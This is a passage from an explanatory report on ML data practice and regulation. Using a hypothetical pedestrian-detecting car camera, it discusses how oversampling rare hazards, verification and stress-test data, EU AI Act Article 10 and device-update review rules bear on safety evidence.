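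The weakest part of the scheme is that it requires stress tests only "if applicable". A test set in real proportions has too few patients with a rare, dangerous condition to show how often a device misses it, so the stress test is the main evidence about that condition and should not be optional. Liu and Yu define a stress test as one that uses rare or special real samples, so simulated frames of a child on an unlit road would not count. Perturbed or generated inputs belong to a separate adversarial test, which the scheme also requires only where applicable.

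The regulator has also proposed certified "assessment datasets" that manufacturers never see. An independent laboratory tests each device on them, so all devices for the same disease are tested on the same cases and no manufacturer can tune its device to the test. Using the datasets is voluntary, though Liu and Yu consider it a strong advantage in an application.

Liu and Yu acknowledge that there is little direct public evidence that the regulator's approach makes devices safer. The regulator publishes review summaries for only some approved devices, and most of those summaries omit whether the device was tested on an assessment dataset.

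### Verification data that test a model to breaking point

AMLAS divides data into three sets. Developers train and tune a model on the development data, then check candidate models on the internal test data. They do not see the third set, the verification data. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the people who collect the verification data need a different mindset from the developers, because their aim is "testing the models to breaking point" by finding realistic ways the model could fail.

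One example is a car driving with its high beam on in fog and rain, on an icy road, as another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. The car has to handle this combination of conditions, but it is so unlikely that a development set meant to represent normal driving will probably not include it, although a good verification set might.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the method, is more explicit about proportions. It calls for development data to be balanced, but for verification data to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause problems. In its example, the developer of a system that recognises road signs requires equal numbers of every sign in the British highway code, but finds too few warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, too many speed limit signs and too little heavy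 rain. The remedy is to merge the wildlife signs into one class, discard some of the speed limit signs and add synthetic rain.

Merging classes balances data without copying examples or making new recordings. The model can then no longer distinguish one animal from another, which may not matter if the car should respond to all the signs the same way. The camera's developer could similarly merge people and large animals lying on the road into one class, since the car should stop for both. That would give the network more examples of bodies on the road, but the developer would still have to test detection of people separately, because good results on deer could hide poor results on people.

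The method is inconsistent about balance, and a developer needs to resolve this. Its argument about data covers the development, internal test and verification sets together and includes a claim that the data meet the balance requirements, but Paterson and colleagues also say that verification data need not be balanced. The simplest solution is to write separate requirements for each set, such as classes of equal size for the development data and a minimum number of encounters in each difficult condition for the verification data.

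### How one safety argument can use both kinds of test

A test set with real-world proportions shows how often a model will fail in use, and verification data concentrated on difficult conditions show where it fails, so the same network can pass one test and fail the other.

In the road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues require the system to detect the stop sign in 95% of frames that have one within 80 metres. Suppose a network detects 97% in clear weather and 80% in dense fog. If fog affects 2% of these frames on real roads, the overall rate is 96.7% and the network passes. If half the verification frames show fog, the rate is 88.5% and it fails. Both results are correct, so the requirement has to specify whether 95% is an average over normal driving or a minimum for every condition.

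Paterson and colleagues set a performance requirement and a robustness requirement. The first is a minimum mean average precision of 0.90, and the second applies the same minimum across defined ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A representative test set can support the performance claim and verification data can support the robustness claim, so one safety argument can include both. However, a score of 0.90 won't necessarily mean the same thing on both sets, because average precision depends partly on how common stop signs are in the data.

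Their limit on false detections shows why the argument also needs representative data. The limit allows the system to report a nonexistent stop sign in just under 1% of frames, or nearly 360 times an hour at ten frames a second. The developer could not learn from a test devoted to fog and obscured signs whether the rest of the car could cope with that many false detections on an ordinary journey.

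The two kinds of data are most useful in combination. For fog, Paterson and colleagues propose adding more and more artificial fog until the network no longer meets the requirement, which happens at a level of 0.5 in their illustration. If normal operation never involves thicker fog than that, the developer can argue that the network is robust enough. But if representative recordings show thicker fog in one hour out of 500, the developer needs another safeguard for those hours, such as a lower speed.

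Pooled results from the two sets would represent neither normal driving nor any particular difficulty unless the developer weighted them by stratum.

Under AMLAS, developers are also expected to fix the weaknesses that verification reveals, which is harder when the verification data is kept secret from them. The verification team could withhold the frames but tell the developers that the network misses people under blankets. The developers would then have to collect their own examples, and the hidden frames would remain a fair test of whether the fix works on people and blankets outside those examples. The team should still replace the hidden set after several rounds of such hints.

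### What "representative" means in the EU AI Act

Article 10 applies to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have "the appropriate statistical properties". A combination of data sets can meet these requirements even if the individual sets do not. (Cars have their own approval rules, so the camera serves here only to illustrate the wording.)

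Article 10 doesn't define "sufficiently representative". It could be read proportionally, to mean that each kind of case is about as common in the data set as in use. This reading is close to the ordinary statistical meaning, and the article's reference to statistical properties supports it. With w = 100, the camera's training data would not meet this standard, because a person is lying on the road in 0.99% of the draws but only 0.01% of real frames.

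On the other reading, a training set is representative if it includes enough of every kind of case for the system to do its job. The words "sufficiently" and "in view of the intended purpose" support this reading. Article 10 also requires measures against biases that could affect people's health and safety, and giving more weight to a neglected dangerous case can be such a measure.

The coverage reading makes more sense for training data. A developer can give the 100 rare frames more weight by multiplying their loss by 100 or by storing 100 copies of each. Both methods train the network on the same weighted average loss, but only copying changes the proportions in the stored data. A law that required matching proportions would therefore permit the first method and forbid the second.

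The coverage reading can also be stricter than the proportional one. If all 20 encounters happened under street lamps, the original million frames could match the proportions on the recorded roads and still show no one on an unlit road. That dataset might pass under the proportional reading, but it would fail under the coverage reading if the car is meant to drive on unlit roads. Article 10 requires developers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and ways to address them.

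It also matters which population the data represent. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, although both men and women would need it. Even a proportional sample from the hospitals that supplied such data would not represent the intended patients. Article 10 addresses this by referring to the people, place and setting for which the developer intends the system.

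Test data need more than coverage. The balanced test set in the earlier example covered both classes well, but gave a precision of 99% for a detector whose precision on the road would be 0.94%. To have "appropriate" statistical properties, data used to estimate false alarms need real proportions, or at least a record of the proportions that lets the developer correct the estimate. The most sensible interpretation is therefore that "appropriate" depends on what each data set is for. ISO/IEC TS 12791 explicitly makes a similar distinction by exempting some training data from its rule on representativeness, but Article 10 contains no such exemption.

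The provision on combining data sets helps only if "representative" means coverage rather than real proportions. The camera's skewed training data and representative test set together contain 10,100 rare frames out of 2,009,900, or 0.50%. This is still 50 times the real frequency, so the combined data would not be proportional either. But a test set with the real proportions and a stress test set with enough rare cases can complement each other.

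### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU amended the Act partly because the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. A developer who has to interpret "sufficiently representative" in the meantime would be wise to document the reasoning.

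The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or to property. Systems intended solely for convenience or user assistance do not count. A detector that triggers emergency braking would have a safety function, but the same network might not if its provider sold it only as a convenience feature. The network would still need to handle rare cases just as well on the road, but Article 10 might no longer require this.

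The Act allows companies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. This rule has moved from Article 10 to Article 4a and now covers more companies, including those that use AI systems made by others. A developer might rely on it to check whether the rare frames include people with different skin colours, since a detector could otherwise perform worse on some of them at night without anyone noticing.

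### When new training data require a new review

A developer who changes w or adds new encounters has to retrain the network, and the version in use may then no longer be the approved one. Liu and Yu explain that in China, the review of an update that adds training data depends on how the update affects performance. If the difference in performance from the registered version is statistically significant, the change is major and the manufacturer must submit the device again. Otherwise, the change is minor and the manufacturer can manage it internally.

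This rule could work badly for rare cases. Suppose the old camera network detected the people in all 20 test encounters and the new one misses five of them. If the two networks were equally good, each of those five disagreements could have gone either way, so the chance that all five would favour the same network is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

This is above the usual 5% limit, so the difference would not be significant, even though the new network misses a quarter of the people. An increase from 520 to 600 false alarms in a million frames would be significant if the frames were independent, because chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. The extra false alarms would therefore count as a major change, and the missed people, a more serious problem, as a minor one. A reviewer could still object on the principle that changes affecting safety are major, but a better rule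 would set a minimum detection rate for each named hazard and require enough encounters to check it.

Liu and Yu contrast this with the US regulator, the FDA, which lets manufacturers plan certain changes in advance and make them under its oversight. A plan for the camera could specify the allowed range of w and the tests each new version must pass.

Deploying a system can also reveal dangerous cases that nobody had thought to oversample. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users found that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. Oversampling only cancers that the system might overlook entirely would have given this problem no extra weight in the training data.

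### Records that would justify the skew

Under AMLAS, developers should keep a log of their decisions about collecting, processing and augmenting data, and justify any imbalance that remains. The Chinese checklist in Liu and Yu includes the methods and ratio of augmentation, and the distribution of the data after each preparation step. Article 10 covers design choices, the origin of the data, assumptions and gaps. These requirements overlap enough that one set of records can serve all three. The records for the camera might look like this (the test results are invented).

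| Record | Entry for the camera |
|---|---|
| Reason | A missed person may die, and a network trained with w = 1 missed 40 of 100 person frames |
| Source | Real recordings from the developer's own cars, no simulated frames |
| Proportion | 0.01% of recorded frames, 0.99% of training draws (each rare frame repeated 100 times) |
| Encounters | 20, with an average of five frames each; 12 are the only one of their type |
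| Known gaps | No encounters on unlit roads |
| Test evidence, real proportions | 520 false alarms in a million frames |
| Test evidence, rare cases | 2% of people missed on lit roads (100 encounters), 20% on unlit roads (300 encounters) |

Developers can easily leave out the number of encounters, because neither Article 10 nor Liu and Yu's checklist mentions it. Without it, 10,000 draws of people lying on the road would look like plenty of evidence, even if they came from only 20 encounters. The Chinese regulator also expects a graph of performance against the amount of training data, to show that there is enough data. For the rare class, the horizontal axis should count encounters. If it counted draws, the developer could extend the graph indefinitely by repeating the same 20 encounters, and a flat line would show only that more repetition doesn't help.

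The source entry should also record who labelled the rare frames and how they settled disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which a model made 30% fewer errors with labels from specialists who had resolved their disagreements than with labels decided by majority vote. Oversampling also repeats labelling errors, so a second check of the 100 rare frames is well worth the small effort. If the developer adds simulated frames, the log should include the simulator's settings so that someone else can reproduce the frames.

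Each known gap in the training data needs a matching test. Here the data include nobody on an unlit road, and in the stress test the network misses one person in five there. A larger w would not fix this, so the developer has to record new encounters or limit where the car can rely on the camera. Liu and Yu describe the same approach for medical devices, where poor results in a subgroup can lead to restrictions on use and warnings in the instructions. For the camera, the restriction might be a speed on unlit roads low enough for the car to stop within the distance at which another sensor reliably detects an obstacle.
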